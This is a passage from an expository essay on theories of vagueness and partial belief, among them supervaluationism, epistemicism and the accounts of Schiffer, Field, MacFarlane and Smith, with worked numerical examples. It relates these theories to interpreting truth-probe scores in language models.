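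This limits what compound sentences can show about a truth probe. Suppose a probe gives "Tim, who is 176 cm, is tall and Tek, who is 178 cm, is not" a score close to 0, while giving each man a middling score for being tall. This would be evidence against reading the scores as fuzzy degrees, but it would not show that they are credences, because Lewis's degrees and Edgington's verities would also be close to 0 for this sentence. Even a probe whose scores obeyed every rule of probability could be measuring what share of the admissible lines for "tall" fall below a person's height.

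Philosophers also disagree about whether verities are degrees of *truth*. Edgington argues that they are not new truth values, and suggests that verities and the ordinary division into true and false are non-competing descriptions of the same phenomenon. *Verities and truth-values* rejects this suggestion, arguing that the ordinary division conflicts with plausible principles about how the two descriptions are related.

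### True "or" statements with no true half

The most common complaint about supervaluationism is that "Ann is tall or Ann is not tall" should not be true if neither half is. Normally, someone who accepts an "or" statement can ask which half is true. According to supervaluationism, neither half of this one is, and no further information would change that.

Fine takes the objection seriously but thinks it mixes two senses of "true". If "true" means true on a single precisification, a true "or" statement has a true half, but there are no gaps. If it means true on every precisification, there are gaps, but a true "or" statement no longer needs a true half. He compares this to an ambiguous sentence. John has gone fishing, and someone says, "John went to the bank or he didn't go to the bank." This is true whether "bank" means a riverbank or a place that keeps money, but each half is false on one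 of those readings.

The analogy with ambiguity shows that the position is coherent. But people who use an ambiguous word usually mean one of its senses, while people who say "tall" rarely have an exact line in mind. Fine acknowledges this difference by comparing ambiguity to several pictures on top of each other, and vagueness to one unfinished picture with notes in the margin for completing it.

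The sentence "There is an exact height in millimetres at which people stop being tall" is harder to accept. It is true on every precisification, so supervaluationism counts it as true, even though we can't truly say of any particular height that it is the one. Fine admits that his logic is counterintuitive in places, but he thinks a good account of penumbral connections requires it.

Fine has since developed a different approach. Holliday (2024), in *Vagueness and the Connectives*, explains that under his recent theory one can consistently say that the first person in a sorites series is tall, that the last is not, and that there is no sharp cutoff between any two neighbours. The theory allows this by rejecting the law of excluded middle, the principle that every statement of the form "A or not A" is true.

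### Which lines are admissible?

Supervaluationism explains truth in terms of admissible precisifications. A line at 120 cm would make almost every adult tall, so the theory needs some way to exclude it as inadmissible. In *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle*, Field argues that the obvious explanations of admissibility are circular. One defines a precisification of "rich" as a set that contains everyone who is determinately rich and no one who is determinately not rich, but "determinately" is what the theory was supposed to explain. If we say instead that the only admissible interpretation is the one on which "rich" applies to rich people, there is just one interpretation and no vagueness is left.

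Field does not think this refutes the theory. We cannot define "not" in simpler terms either, but we understand it well. He thinks it is unreasonable to demand a definition of "determinately", and that we should ask what role the idea has in our thinking. Fine similarly leaves "admissible" undefined in the official version of his theory. These replies seem reasonable, but they mean that supervaluationism describes the structure of vagueness without explaining where vagueness comes from.

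"Admissible" also seems to be vague. If a line at 169 cm is admissible for "tall", a line at 168.9 cm seems admissible too, and repeating this step produces another sorites series. Fine calls this higher-order vagueness and deals with it by allowing several admissible *sets* of precisifications, then several sets of those sets, and so on.

### Which measure?

Lewis's degrees of truth require a measure over the admissible lines, which he does not specify. With lines spread evenly from 168 cm to 188 cm, "Ann is tall" has degree 0.5. If the lines in the upper half of the range had three times the weight of those in the lower half, it would have degree 0.25. For sentences with several vague words, the measure must also specify how the lines for those words are correlated. Suppose "Tek is tall" and "Tek is thin" are both true to degree 0.5. If the lines for the two words vary independently, "Tek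 is tall and thin" has degree 0.25. If a strict line for "tall" always goes with a strict line for "thin", it has degree 0.5.

Decock and Douven similarly complain that Edgington does not say what verities derive from or why they should behave like probabilities. They try to answer these questions by representing concepts as regions of a space and deriving verities from how the concepts relate to each other.

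As with fuzzy membership functions, the exact value in a borderline case is partly a matter of choice. But some results are the same for every measure. "Tim is tall and Tek is not" always gets 0, "Tek is tall or Tek is not tall" always gets 1, and Tim's degree is never higher than Tek's. Predictions like these are a safer basis for testing a probe than any particular intermediate value.

### Other ways of combining the verdicts

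One can avoid choosing a measure by going back to Fine's question of whether a statement is true on *every* precisification. But there are other ways to turn many verdicts into one. List, Egré and Dietrich (2026), in *Supervaluationism about vagueness and indeterminacy*, compare them using the theory of judgment aggregation, which studies how a group such as a court can combine its members' opinions. They prove that Fine's rule is the only one that meets five conditions:

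- It gives a result for every possible combination of verdicts, as long as each precisification follows classical logic.
- Anything that follows logically from true statements is also true.
- If the precisifications agree about everything, the result is what they agree on.
- The result for a statement depends only on the verdicts on that statement.
- Every precisification makes a difference in at least some cases.

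The fourth condition is the most controversial. It prevents us from working out the status of "Ann is tall or Ann is not tall" from the status of its halves, as critics of true "or" statements want to do. One alternative, strong Kleene logic, starts with Fine's gaps for simple statements but uses fixed rules for compounds. This makes "Ann is tall or Ann is not tall" neither true nor false. But it does the same to "Tim is tall and Tek is not", which brings back the problem of linked claims.

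If we replace the second condition with a mirror-image condition about statements that are *not* true, the only possible rule is subvaluationism, on which a statement is true if it is true on at least one precisification, and false if it is false on at least one. List and colleagues mention a 19th-century New York court case about whether whale oil was a kind of fish oil. If both the everyday and the scientific meanings of "fish" are admissible, the claim that it was is neither true nor false for Fine, but both true and false for a subvaluationist. Likewise, someone labelling "Ann, who is 178 cm, is tall" for a probe's training data would have no correct label on Fine's view and two correct labels on the subvaluationist's.

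Subvaluationism has the opposite problem with compounds, because an "and" statement can fail to be true even though both halves are true. If Ann is a borderline case, "Ann is tall" and "Ann is not tall" are both true, but "Ann is tall and Ann is not tall" is not true, because it is false on every precisification.

Epistemicism fits into the same framework. If every statement must be either true or false but not both, no rule meets the other conditions. If we drop the requirement that every precisification makes a difference, the only rules left are those on which a single precisification decides everything. List and colleagues call such a rule a dictatorship and connect it to the epistemicist's belief in one correct line that we cannot identify. This last result holds only if there are finitely many precisifications, which is doubtful for "tall" because heights vary continuously. The results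 for supervaluationism and subvaluationism hold with infinitely many precisifications too.

A majority rule counts a statement as true if it is true on more than half of the precisifications. For a single word like "tall", the results are consistent, because the possible cutoffs can be ordered by height and the middle one decides. With two vague words, the results can be inconsistent. Suppose there are three precisifications. Carl is tall and bald on the first, tall but not bald on the second, and bald but not tall on the third. "Carl is tall" and "Carl is bald" are each true on two of the three, but "Carl is tall and bald" is true on only one. The majority rule therefore makes the first two statements true and the third false, which is a contradiction. List and colleagues show that, for simple combinations of two claims, requiring more than two thirds of the precisifications guarantees consistency.

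Sorting statements into true and false at a probe score of 0.5 carries the same risk. Scores of 0.67, 0.67 and 0.33 for the three statements about Carl would be coherent both as shares of precisifications and as credences, and would lead to a contradiction only if someone applied that cutoff.

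## Partial belief in borderline claims

Someone who reads "Ann, who is 178 cm, is tall" knows her height and understands the word, but will probably neither fully believe the sentence nor fully disbelieve it. Fuzzy logic and supervaluationism describe how true the sentence is. They don't say what this halfway attitude is, and a truth probe that picks up anything like belief would presumably respond to the attitude. Philosophers have given three main answers:

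- Epistemicists say it is an ordinary credence about a boundary that we cannot know.
- Schiffer says it is a separate kind of partial belief with its own rules.
- Field says it is a low degree of belief in the claim together with a low degree of belief in its negation.

### Epistemicism

The philosopher Timothy Williamson is the best-known defender of epistemicism, which holds that either 178 cm is above the line for "tall" or it isn't, and that there was a last second at which you were young. Our attitude to the claim that Ann is tall is then like our uncertainty about whether she is over 180 cm when nobody has told us her height.

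Even if we cannot know where the line for "tall" is, we should be able to have a credence about where it is. MacFarlane (2020), in *Indeterminacy as Indecision*, gives the example of a 0.75 credence that the line is between 185 cm and 190 cm. If Ann is 178 cm tall, a credence in "Ann is tall" is a credence that the line is below 178 cm, so the rules of probability apply to vague claims as well as precise ones.

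It is hard to see what would put the line in one place rather than another. Epistemicists reply that the way people use "tall" somehow determines it, and that we shouldn't expect to trace how. They point out that someone can understand "at least as tall as the Empire State Building" without knowing the height in metres. But in that example the building's height sets the threshold, and MacFarlane notes that epistemicists have nothing similar to point to for "tall".

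The case for epistemicism is stronger than this makes it sound, because the alternatives have to answer a short argument of Williamson's. In *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle*, Field gives a version about Joe, whose finances make him a borderline case of "rich":

1. Joe is rich or Joe is not rich.
2. If Joe is rich, it is a fact that he is rich, and if he is not rich, it is a fact that he is not.
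3. Therefore, there is a fact about whether Joe is rich.

Anyone who thinks there is no such fact has to reject one of the premises or the inference, and rejecting the first premise means giving up a law of classical logic.

Field still finds the conclusion "beyond belief". He thinks it confuses questions that we cannot answer with questions that have no answer. Physics may prevent us from ever learning some details about the inside of a black hole, but there could be facts about them. But once we know everything about Joe's income, assets and debts, whether he is rich doesn't seem to be a hidden fact of that sort.

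The way people talk about borderline cases is also a problem for epistemicism. If we can't quite judge a man's height by eye, we might say "Miguel is probably taller than that pole." But if we know his exact height and he is a borderline case, MacFarlane thinks "Miguel is probably tall" would sound odd, because it suggests that we are unsure of his height. He thinks we would more naturally say "We could count Miguel as tall." If both cases involved uncertainty about a fact, as epistemicism holds, "probably" should sound right in both. These are one philosopher's judgments about a few sentences, though, and some speakers may disagree.

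### Schiffer's vagueness-related partial belief

In *The Things We Mean* (2003), Schiffer distinguishes standard partial belief, which is ordinary credence and reflects uncertainty, from vagueness-related partial belief, which reflects ambivalence. An ambivalent person feels pulled towards both verdicts without thinking that one of them is determinately right.

MacFarlane illustrates the difference with two pairs of coins. First, suppose someone is about to toss two fair coins, A and B. You should believe to degree 0.5 that A will land heads and to degree 0.5 that B will land tails. The tosses are independent, so you should believe to degree 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 that both will happen.

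Now suppose A is borderline shiny and B is borderline old. You have looked at both coins carefully, and you believe to degree 0.5 that A is shiny and to degree 0.5 that B is old. The same multiplication would give "A is shiny and B is old" a degree of 0.25, but this seems too low. It doesn't seem irrational to half-believe the whole sentence, or to believe it as much as its negation.

Schiffer therefore proposes that vagueness-related partial beliefs follow the rules of fuzzy logic, so that the degree for an "and" sentence is the lowest degree among its parts. The difference between this rule and multiplying the degrees grows with the number of claims. If Miguel is a borderline case of "tall", "bald", "smart" and "funny", and each claim has a degree of 0.5, multiplying gives about 0.06 for all four. An epistemicist who treats the four boundaries as independent should be fairly confident that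 Miguel doesn't have all four qualities. Schiffer thinks we are about as ambivalent about the combination as about each part.

Schiffer also lists differences that do not involve compound sentences. As MacFarlane reports Schiffer's view, vagueness-related partial beliefs do not make it sensible to speculate about the answer, to bet on it, or to say that there is at least a fifty-fifty chance of it. We can also have them when we think nobody could be in a better position to judge.

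Wright (2006) draws a new objection to epistemicism from partial belief in borderline claims, in *Vagueness-related Partial Belief and the Constitution of Borderline Cases*. In an example adapted from Schiffer, Tom loses hair and gains fat until he is a borderline case of both "bald" and "fat". Someone who can only look at him considers two precise claims, that he weighs over 220 pounds and that he has fewer than 7,000 hairs. If their chance of being right is 0.6 for each claim but only 0.36 for both together, they might accept each claim but should reject the combination. But someone who hesitantly accepts that Tom is fat and that he is bald can just as hesitantly accept that he is both. For an epistemicist, all four claims concern definite facts for which the evidence is insufficient, so the vague claims should combine in the same way as the precise ones.

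An epistemicist could reply that people are careless about combining vague claims, and the argument relies on thought experiments rather than data. Someone could also try to get 0.5 for "A is shiny and B is old" from the rules of probability, by supposing that a strict standard for "shiny" always goes with a strict standard for "old". But "A is shiny and B is not old" would then have a degree of 0, although it seems just as acceptable. On Schiffer's view, both sentences have a degree of 0.5.

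### Where Schiffer's rules go wrong

Schiffer borrows the rules of fuzzy logic, so his view has the same problem with linked claims, such as those about Tim and the taller Tek. MacFarlane finds a similar problem with "if" sentences, many of which Schiffer also regards as indeterminate. Suppose nobody tossed a certain coin. On Schiffer's view, you might half-believe "if someone had tossed it, it would have landed heads" and half-believe "if someone had tossed it, it would have landed tails". By his rules, you should then half-believe that both claims are true, although the coin could not have landed on both sides.

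Schiffer's theory does worst when a claim is vague and information is also missing, as with "Ann is tall" when nobody has given her height. Schiffer allows someone to have both kinds of partial belief in the same claim. Under his basic law, the person's standard and vagueness-related degrees of belief in the claim, plus both degrees of belief in its negation, must add up to 1.

MacFarlane tests this law with Frank, whose number of hairs is uncertain. The table shows what an observer would believe about "Frank is bald" if they knew the number.

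| Hairs | Chance | Attitude if the observer knew this |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | Full standard belief |
| 18 | 0.3 | Vagueness-related belief of 0.8 |
| 37 | 0.3 | Vagueness-related belief of 0.5 |
| 5,000 | 0.2 | Full standard disbelief |

The observer's standard belief that Frank is bald is 0.2, which comes from the possibility that he has no hair. Their vagueness-related belief that he is bald is a weighted sum over the two borderline possibilities, (0.3 × 0.8) + (0.3 × 0.5) = 0.39. For "Frank is not bald", the standard belief is 0.2 and the vagueness-related belief is (0.3 × 0.2) + (0.3 × 0.5) = 0.21. The four beliefs add up to 1, as they should.

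The second case is about Mary's height. There is a 0.3 chance that she is 6 feet 4 inches and clearly tall, and a 0.3 chance that she is 4 feet 8 inches and clearly not. There is a 0.2 chance that she is 5 feet 10 inches, which would give "Mary is tall" a vagueness-related belief of 0.8, and a 0.2 chance that she is 5 feet 8 inches, which would give it 0.5. The standard beliefs that she is tall and that she is not are therefore 0.3 each, and the corresponding vagueness-related beliefs are 0.26 and 0.14. All four also add up to 1.

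Frank's hair is unrelated to Mary's height, so Schiffer's rules for independent claims should determine how strongly to believe "Frank is bald and Mary is tall".

| Attitude | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Standard belief in the claim | 0.2 × 0.3 | 0.06 |
| Standard belief in its negation | 0.2 + 0.3 − (0.2 × 0.3) | 0.44 |
| Vagueness-related belief in the claim | the smaller of 0.39 and 0.26 | 0.26 |
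| Vagueness-related belief in its negation | the larger of 0.21 and 0.14 | 0.21 |
| **Total** | | **0.97** |

The total should be 1, so the rules contradict the basic law. Schiffer's worked example, with standard beliefs of 0.4 and vagueness-related beliefs of 0.1 throughout, does add up to 1, but MacFarlane calls this "a lucky accident".

The total is 0.03 short of 1 because we applied the fuzzy rules to averages. The standard beliefs add up to 0.5, so the vagueness-related ones should also add up to 0.5, but the smaller of one pair of averages and the larger of another need not do so. If we instead apply the fuzzy rules to each combination of hair count and height and then average the results, the two vagueness-related beliefs are about 0.31 and 0.19, and the total is 1. It is then less clear why we need two kinds of belief, since we could add the two numbers for a claim and treat the sum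 as a single attitude.

MacFarlane also objects more broadly that Schiffer wants to distinguish the two kinds of belief by the rules they follow, but gives rules for only a few special cases. Schiffer doesn't say how to combine claims that are not independent, or what "independent" means when some of the beliefs are not probabilities. MacFarlane still finds the idea of two kinds of partial belief compelling and hopes someone will develop it properly.

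### Does the attitude explain vagueness?

Schiffer tries to explain what a borderline case is in terms of vagueness-related partial belief. Roughly, Ann is a borderline case of "tall" if someone in ideal conditions for judging could have a vagueness-related partial belief that she is tall. Wright argues that this reverses the order of explanation.

His first point is that the same attitude occurs without ordinary vagueness. Schiffer defines "schmadult" so that it applies to everyone who has reached a certain age, doesn't apply to anyone below a certain lower age, and is undefined for people in between. Wright adds "schmall", which applies to people under five foot six but not to people over six feet. Tim, who is 19 and five foot ten, falls into both gaps. If you half-believe that Tim is a schmadult and half-believe that he is schmall, you will presumably half-believe that he is both, so your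 beliefs combine in the way that is supposed to be distinctive of vagueness, even though the definitions are merely incomplete.

The attitude could also have a cause unrelated to words. Wright imagines a neurological disorder that gives someone a vagueness-related partial belief that it will snow tomorrow. To rule out such cases, Schiffer requires the concept itself to produce the attitude. Wright replies that if something about the concept "tall" makes us ambivalent about Ann, then vagueness consists in that feature of the concept, and our ambivalence is only an effect. He adds that if nothing about the concept makes us ambivalent, the same attitude could occur with any claim, so it can't explain what is special about borderline ones.

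Wright doesn't think this necessarily refutes every psychological account of vagueness, but it is a good reason to be careful about inferring vagueness from a pattern of partial beliefs, whether in a person or in a probe's scores.

### Field's low belief on both sides

Field objects to Schiffer's view that there are two kinds of partial belief with separate laws. He prefers a single kind that behaves like ordinary credence when a claim is certain to have a definite answer, and differently when it might not.

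His rule starts from an ordinary probability function, *P*, and uses the phrase "it is determinate that". The degree of belief in a claim A, which he writes as *Q*(A), is the probability that A is *determinately* the case:

*Q*(A) = *P*(it is determinate that A)

*P* is only a device for calculating *Q*. Field does not think it describes anything in the believer's mind.

Any claim is determinately true, determinately false or neither. If *P* gives the last possibility a probability of *q*₀, the degrees of belief in the claim and its negation add up to 1 − *q*₀. The table below gives illustrative numbers for Ann. The last two rows are for the case where she plays for a volleyball team in which half the players are over 180 cm.

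| Claim | Belief in the claim | Belief in its negation | *q*₀ | Sum of the two beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Ann, who is 178 cm, is tall." | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| "Ann is tall." | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| "Ann is over 180 cm." | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |

The two degrees of belief in the first row add up to only 0.1, but the degree of belief in "Ann is tall or Ann is not tall" is 1. That sentence is a theorem of classical logic, so it is determinately true whatever Ann's height. Field keeps classical logic but gives up the probability rule that would make this degree the sum of the other two.

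This gives Field an answer to Williamson's argument. For a person who is 178 cm tall, the first premise, that she is tall or not tall, has a degree of belief of 1. The two halves of the second premise, taken together, have a degree of only 0.1, and Field thinks the argument fails there. The conclusion, that she is determinately tall or determinately not tall, also has a degree of 0.1.

It also explains the feeling that there is no point in wondering whether Ann is tall. An epistemicist has to divide a total belief of 1 between "tall" and "not tall", while Field's believer declines to do so. Field also uses this attitude to explain the word "determinate". On his account, to regard a claim as indeterminate is to have degrees of belief in it and its negation that add up to less than 1. He compares determinacy with objective chance, which we also seem unable to define in simpler terms but understand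 through its connection with our degrees of belief.

Field's pattern is close to the condition for Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's "neither" class, which is that a statement and its negation both lack sufficient support. But a lack of evidence might produce the same pattern. Some philosophers represent a poorly informed person's beliefs by a set of probability functions. If someone has no idea whether Ann is over 180 cm, the functions in the set might assign that claim every probability from 0 to 1. The lowest probabilities for the claim and its negation are then both 0, although the claim is not vague.

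Field's reply is that these lowest values combine differently from his degrees of belief. His degrees must satisfy the following condition, which the statistician Glenn Shafer used in a theory that had nothing to do with vagueness:

*Q*(A or B) ≥ *Q*(A) + *Q*(B) − *Q*(A and B)

Let A be "this fair coin will land heads", and let B be "this coin will land heads if Ann is over 180 cm, and tails if she is not". A and B each have a probability of 0.5, since the coin has an even chance of landing on the side that matches Ann's height, whatever her height is. The probability of "A and B" could be anything from 0 to 0.5, depending on how likely Ann is to be over 180 cm, and the probability of "A or B" could be anything from 0.5 to 1. With the lowest value in each case, the condition requires 0.5 to be at least 0.5 + 0.5 − 0 = 1, which is false. So vagueness and lack of evidence can both produce low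 numbers for a claim and its negation, and only compound sentences would show which of the two causes is responsible.

Field's rule is less good at capturing how strongly people lean toward a verdict. If Ann and Ben are both certain to be borderline cases, "Ann is tall" and "Ben is tall" both have a degree of belief of 0, although Ben is 5 cm taller and most people would sooner call him tall. Field can give Ben a higher number only if there is some doubt about whether he is a borderline case. Wright describes the usual reaction to a sorites series as a gradual loss of confidence in one verdict, a point at which both verdicts are equally attractive, and then growing confidence in the other. Schiffer's degrees match this description better.

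### Indecision instead of uncertainty

In his later work, MacFarlane agrees with Schiffer that our attitude to borderline cases is not uncertainty, but he criticises Schiffer for listing how the two differ without explaining why. MacFarlane's explanation is that we have not decided where to draw the line. Calling Miguel tall is partly a claim about his height and partly a plan for using the word "tall". Until we have made that plan, there is nothing to be right or wrong about, so there is no point in speculating or betting.

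Suppose a conversation is 80% likely to settle on a cutoff for "tall" that is below Miguel's height. It doesn't follow that Miguel is 80% likely to be tall. MacFarlane compares this with a woman choosing between farming and the arts, who would prefer to live in the country if she farmed and in the city if she chose the arts. Even if she is 80% likely to choose the arts, it would be wrong to say there is an 80% chance that she already prefers the city, because she has not decided.

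Treating the line as undecided handles mixed cases without a second kind of belief. Each possible line gives a claim an ordinary probability, so an undecided line gives it a range of probabilities. Sometimes that range is a single number. MacFarlane supposes that we have narrowed the line for "tall" to somewhere between 185 cm and 195 cm, and that Miguel is equally likely to be 180 cm or 200 cm. The credence that he is tall should then be exactly 0.5, because wherever we draw the line in that range, he is tall at 200 cm and not tall at 180 cm.

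Frank's case shows how much the theories differ. A strict line for "bald" might include only having no hair, which has a probability of 0.2. Including 18 hairs raises the probability to 0.5, and including 37 raises it to 0.8. The epistemicist's row in the table assumes a credence of 0.8 that the one true line includes 18 hairs and 0.5 that it includes 37.

| View | "Frank is bald" | "Frank is not bald" |
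|---|---|---|
| Epistemicism | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| Schiffer | 0.2 standard, 0.39 vagueness-related | 0.2 standard, 0.21 vagueness-related |
| Field, if 18 and 37 hairs are certainly borderline | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| MacFarlane | anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8, depending on the line | 1 minus the value for "bald" on the same line |

MacFarlane also has to give up some of Schiffer's comparisons. We can be more committed to a man's being bald if he has 100 hairs than if he has 150, because any cutoff that makes the second man bald also makes the first man bald. But "Tom is bald" and "Tom is smart" aren't ordered in this way, so MacFarlane can't say that we believe one more strongly than the other. People do seem to make such comparisons, at least roughly.

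MacFarlane's view has a more surprising consequence for creatures that do not plan how to use their concepts. Frogs sort things into food and non-food, but he doubts that they can deliberate about where to draw the line. He accepts that it makes no sense to call a frog's thoughts either vague or precise. By the same reasoning, a middling internal score in a language model would reflect this kind of indecision only if the model could in some sense decide where "tall" begins.

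### Ngo and Wentworth on uncertainty that no data could remove

Two AI safety researchers, Richard Ngo and John Wentworth, argued over a related question on the forum LessWrong. In *Why I'm not a Bayesian*, Ngo (2024) objects to the idea that an ideal reasoner would assign credences to claims that are either true or false. He thinks we also need degrees of truth, both for vague words and for approximations, such as saying that a shop is 500 metres away when the distance is slightly different. He doesn't endorse fuzzy logic as a whole, and admits he can't say what it means for a claim to be true to one degree rather than another.

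In the comments, Wentworth called degrees of truth a step in the wrong direction. "Large" has several interpretations, and a theory needs to explain how people choose between them in context. A single number for the sentence doesn't explain this. The error in an approximation is also a different quantity from a degree of truth. If someone says the shop is 500 metres away and it is 520, the error is 20 metres.

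Ngo replied with the example of a friend who says that humanity will be extinct in 100 years. Would it count as extinction if our descendants had engineered themselves into a different species, or if everyone had been frozen for later revival? If the friend has never considered these possibilities, there is no fact about whether the claim was meant to cover them.

Wentworth agreed that there may be no further information that would settle the question, but said that a probabilistic model can represent this as uncertainty. Such models contain latent variables, which we infer rather than observe directly. What the friend meant could be one of them. Wentworth argued that a latent variable can remain uncertain even for someone who knows the complete physical state of the world. For example, a simpler model might treat people's heights as random draws from a bell curve. Even after measuring everyone,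 we would not know exactly where the centre of the curve was, because slightly different curves could have produced the same heights.

Wentworth's account sounds like epistemicism, but it doesn't need a hidden fact about where the line for "tall" is, because his uncertainty is about a latent variable in his model. That avoids Field's complaint about unknowable facts, but it also weakens the usual link between credences and bets, since no event could settle a bet on the latent variable.

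One of Ngo's examples is a problem for both probabilities and fuzzy degrees of truth. "The Earth is a sphere" is mostly true, and it is exactly true that every point on a sphere's surface is equally far from the centre. Together, these imply that every point on the Earth's surface is equally far from its centre, which seems ridiculous because it would mean there are no mountains. If "the Earth is a sphere" had a probability of 0.8, this conclusion would have a probability of at least 0.8. Machina's rule for how much truth an inference preserves gives the same minimum for its degree of truth, 0.8 + 1 − 1 = 0.8. Ngo concludes that we should judge whole models by how close they are to the truth, instead of giving each sentence a number. One could also say that "sphere" is used loosely in the claim about the Earth and strictly in the claim about spheres, which would be closer to Wentworth's view.

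Compound sentences would separate the two positions better, but they don't all support the same one. Fuzzy rules seem to work better for the shiny and old coins, while probabilities seem to work better for Tim and Tek.

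## Degree of belief as expected degree of truth

Ordinary probabilities suit the two tossed coins, while fuzzy rules seem to suit the shiny coin and the old one. Schiffer explained this by proposing two kinds of partial belief. Smith, who defends fuzzy degrees of truth, thinks there is a single kind that behaves differently in different situations. He holds that your degree of belief in a claim is its expected degree of truth.

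"Expected" has its statistical sense here. The expected result of rolling a die is 3.5, the average of the six possible results, although no roll gives 3.5. The expected degree of truth is likewise an average of the degrees of truth a claim might have, weighted by how likely each one is.

### The formula

A possible world is a complete way things might be. For each world *w*, Smith needs the probability *P*(*w*), which is how likely the person thinks it is that *w* is the actual world, and the degree *S*(*w*) to which the claim S is true in *w*. With *n* possible worlds:

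degree of belief in S = *P*(*w*₁) × *S*(*w*₁) + … + *P*(*w*ₙ) × *S*(*w*ₙ)

For "Ann is tall", we can group the worlds by Ann's height. Suppose you think there is an 80% chance that she is 173 cm and a 20% chance that she is 183 cm. On the earlier scale from 168 cm to 188 cm, these heights make her tall to degrees 0.25 and 0.75. Your degree of belief should then be (0.8 × 0.25) + (0.2 × 0.75) = 0.35.

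Zadeh used the same calculation in 1968 to define the probability of a fuzzy event, such as tomorrow being a warm day. Smith adds the claim that a degree of belief is this average.

If a claim is crisp, the formula gives its ordinary probability, because only worlds in which the claim is true contribute, and each adds its whole probability. For example, "Ann is over 180 cm" is true to degree 0 at 173 cm and to degree 1 at 183 cm, so its expected degree of truth is (0.8 × 0) + (0.2 × 1) = 0.2. The formula also gives the ordinary probability of compounds of crisp claims, so beliefs about crisp claims obey all the rules of probability.

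If you know that Ann is 178 cm, that height has a probability of 1, so your degree of belief that she is tall equals the degree of truth, 0.5. Since Smith's degrees of truth follow the fuzzy rules, so do your degrees of belief about people whose heights you know. He uses this to explain why the shiny and old coins seem to behave differently from the tossed ones.

The formula also covers Frank, whose number of hairs is uncertain. If we treat the vagueness-related beliefs in MacFarlane's example as degrees of truth, the degree of belief that Frank is bald is:

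(0.2 × 1) + (0.3 × 0.8) + (0.3 × 0.5) + (0.2 × 0) = 0.59

This is the sum of Schiffer's two numbers for "Frank is bald", 0.2 and 0.39. It is also the epistemicist's credence from the earlier comparison, so a score of 0.59 would not favour any of the three theories.

Smith's formula also avoids the inconsistency that MacFarlane found in Schiffer's rules, because it applies the fuzzy rules within each possible world and then averages the results across worlds. It gives "Frank is bald and Mary is tall" a degree of belief of about 0.37 and its negation about 0.63.

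The degrees of belief in the two halves are 0.59 and 0.56. Multiplying them gives 0.33, and taking the smaller gives 0.56, so neither rule gives 0.37. When a claim is vague and information is missing, Smith's theory predicts that beliefs will follow neither the fuzzy rule for "and" nor the multiplication rule for independent probabilities.

Linked claims are still a problem. Someone who knows both men's heights would have to believe "Tim is tall and Tek is not" to degree 0.4, although Tek is taller. One could keep Smith's formula but replace his degrees of truth with Lewis's, which are the share of admissible lines for "tall" on which a claim is true. The claim about Tim and Tek would then get 0, and beliefs would obey the rules of probability for vague claims too. But "A is shiny and B is old" would go back to 0.25 if the lines for "shiny" and "old" vary independently. Degrees of belief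 can therefore be treated as expected truth without fuzzy logic, but the values for compound sentences depend on whether fuzzy logic is used.

### What a single number loses

Different sets of values can have the same average. Each row of this table describes what someone might know about Ann, and in each case the formula gives "Ann is tall" a degree of belief of 0.5.

| What the person knows | Possible degrees of truth | Expected degree | Variance |
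|---|---|---|---|
| Ann is 178 cm. | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Ann is 173 cm or 183 cm, with equal chances. | 0.25 or 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.0625 |
| Ann is 165 cm or 190 cm, with equal chances. | 0 or 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The variance is the average squared distance between the possible degrees and the expected degree. If Ann is either 165 cm or 190 cm, the variance is 0.5 × (0 − 0.5)² + 0.5 × (1 − 0.5)² = 0.25. If she is certainly 178 cm, it is 0, because only one degree is possible.

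The variance also measures how much someone's belief is likely to move when they learn Ann's height. Someone who already knows her height will stay at 0.5, while someone who thinks she is either 165 cm or 190 cm will move to 0 or 1.

The variance is not enough by itself either, since it is 0 both for a claim that is certainly half true and for one that is certainly completely true, so we need both numbers. For an expected degree of *m*, the largest possible variance is *m* × (1 − *m*), and a claim reaches it only if it is completely true or completely false in every possible world. If the variance is smaller, the claim is vague enough to be only partly true in some possible worlds.

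For "Frank is bald", the maximum variance is 0.59 × 0.41, or about 0.24, and the actual variance is about 0.12. Roughly half of the maximum comes from not knowing how many hairs Frank has, and the other half from the vagueness of "bald". Schiffer's pair of numbers kept some of this information, but we lose it when we add them together. A truth probe's score is also a single number, so if it is an average of some kind, we can't tell from the score alone what it averages over.

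### One tendency to act

Smith recognizes that vagueness and missing information are different sources of partial belief. He thinks they must still produce a single degree of belief because, like the philosopher Frank Ramsey, he connects belief with action. On this view, the degree to which someone believes something is the strength of their tendency to act as if it were true.

Smith's example is the claim that a dog, Fido, is dangerous. You may be unsure what Fido has done in the past, and "dangerous" is vague. But when Fido barks, you can't both back away slowly and run off screaming. He infers that your tendency to act as if Fido is dangerous has only one strength, even though both your uncertainty and the vagueness affect it.

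Keefe (2017), in *Degrees of belief, expected and actual*, replies that people perform one action at a time, but this doesn't show that a single strength of tendency underlies each action. The same tendency is compatible with many actions, and some tendencies never lead to action.

She also doubts that our behaviour in borderline cases follows degrees of truth. If you are picking a basketball team and want someone tall, you will probably prefer the taller of two borderline candidates. But in an example that Keefe adapts from Edgington, someone who wants coffee may have no wish for a drink halfway between coffee and tea, and making the drink somewhat closer to coffee may not make them want it more.

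One could say that this person really wants something that is *definitely* coffee. Keefe accepts that this may work here but thinks other desires weaken across the borderline cases in ways that match neither "coffee" nor "definitely coffee". Smith sometimes describes the basketball case as one in which taller is always better. Keefe points out that "tall" then plays no part in the explanation. You choose one player over another because you believe he is taller, whether or not you think either is tall.

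Betting raises another problem. Smith thinks it is irrational to bet on a vague claim in the ordinary way, since nothing will settle the bet. If your degree of belief that Ann is over 180 cm is 0.5, you can use it to decide what odds to accept, but if you know she is 178 cm and have the same degree of belief that she is tall, betting would be irrational. So you can't use the number to decide whether to bet unless you also know where it came from.

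Smith argues that his degrees of belief protect people from sets of bets that are certain to lose. His argument relies on an unusual sort of bet, which pays out in proportion to how true the claim is. If Ann is tall to degree 0.5, a one-dollar bet that she is tall pays 50 cents. Keefe considers such bets unworkable because nobody could agree on the payout.

Without ordinary bets, it is hard to measure degrees of belief in vague claims precisely. We could ask someone to choose between two borderline red balls, but comparing claims that use different vague words leads to odd questions. Keefe imagines asking someone who equally wants a red ball and a big rabbit to choose between a borderline red ball and a borderline big rabbit. The choice might be arbitrary, and then we would learn nothing from it about the strength of the two beliefs.

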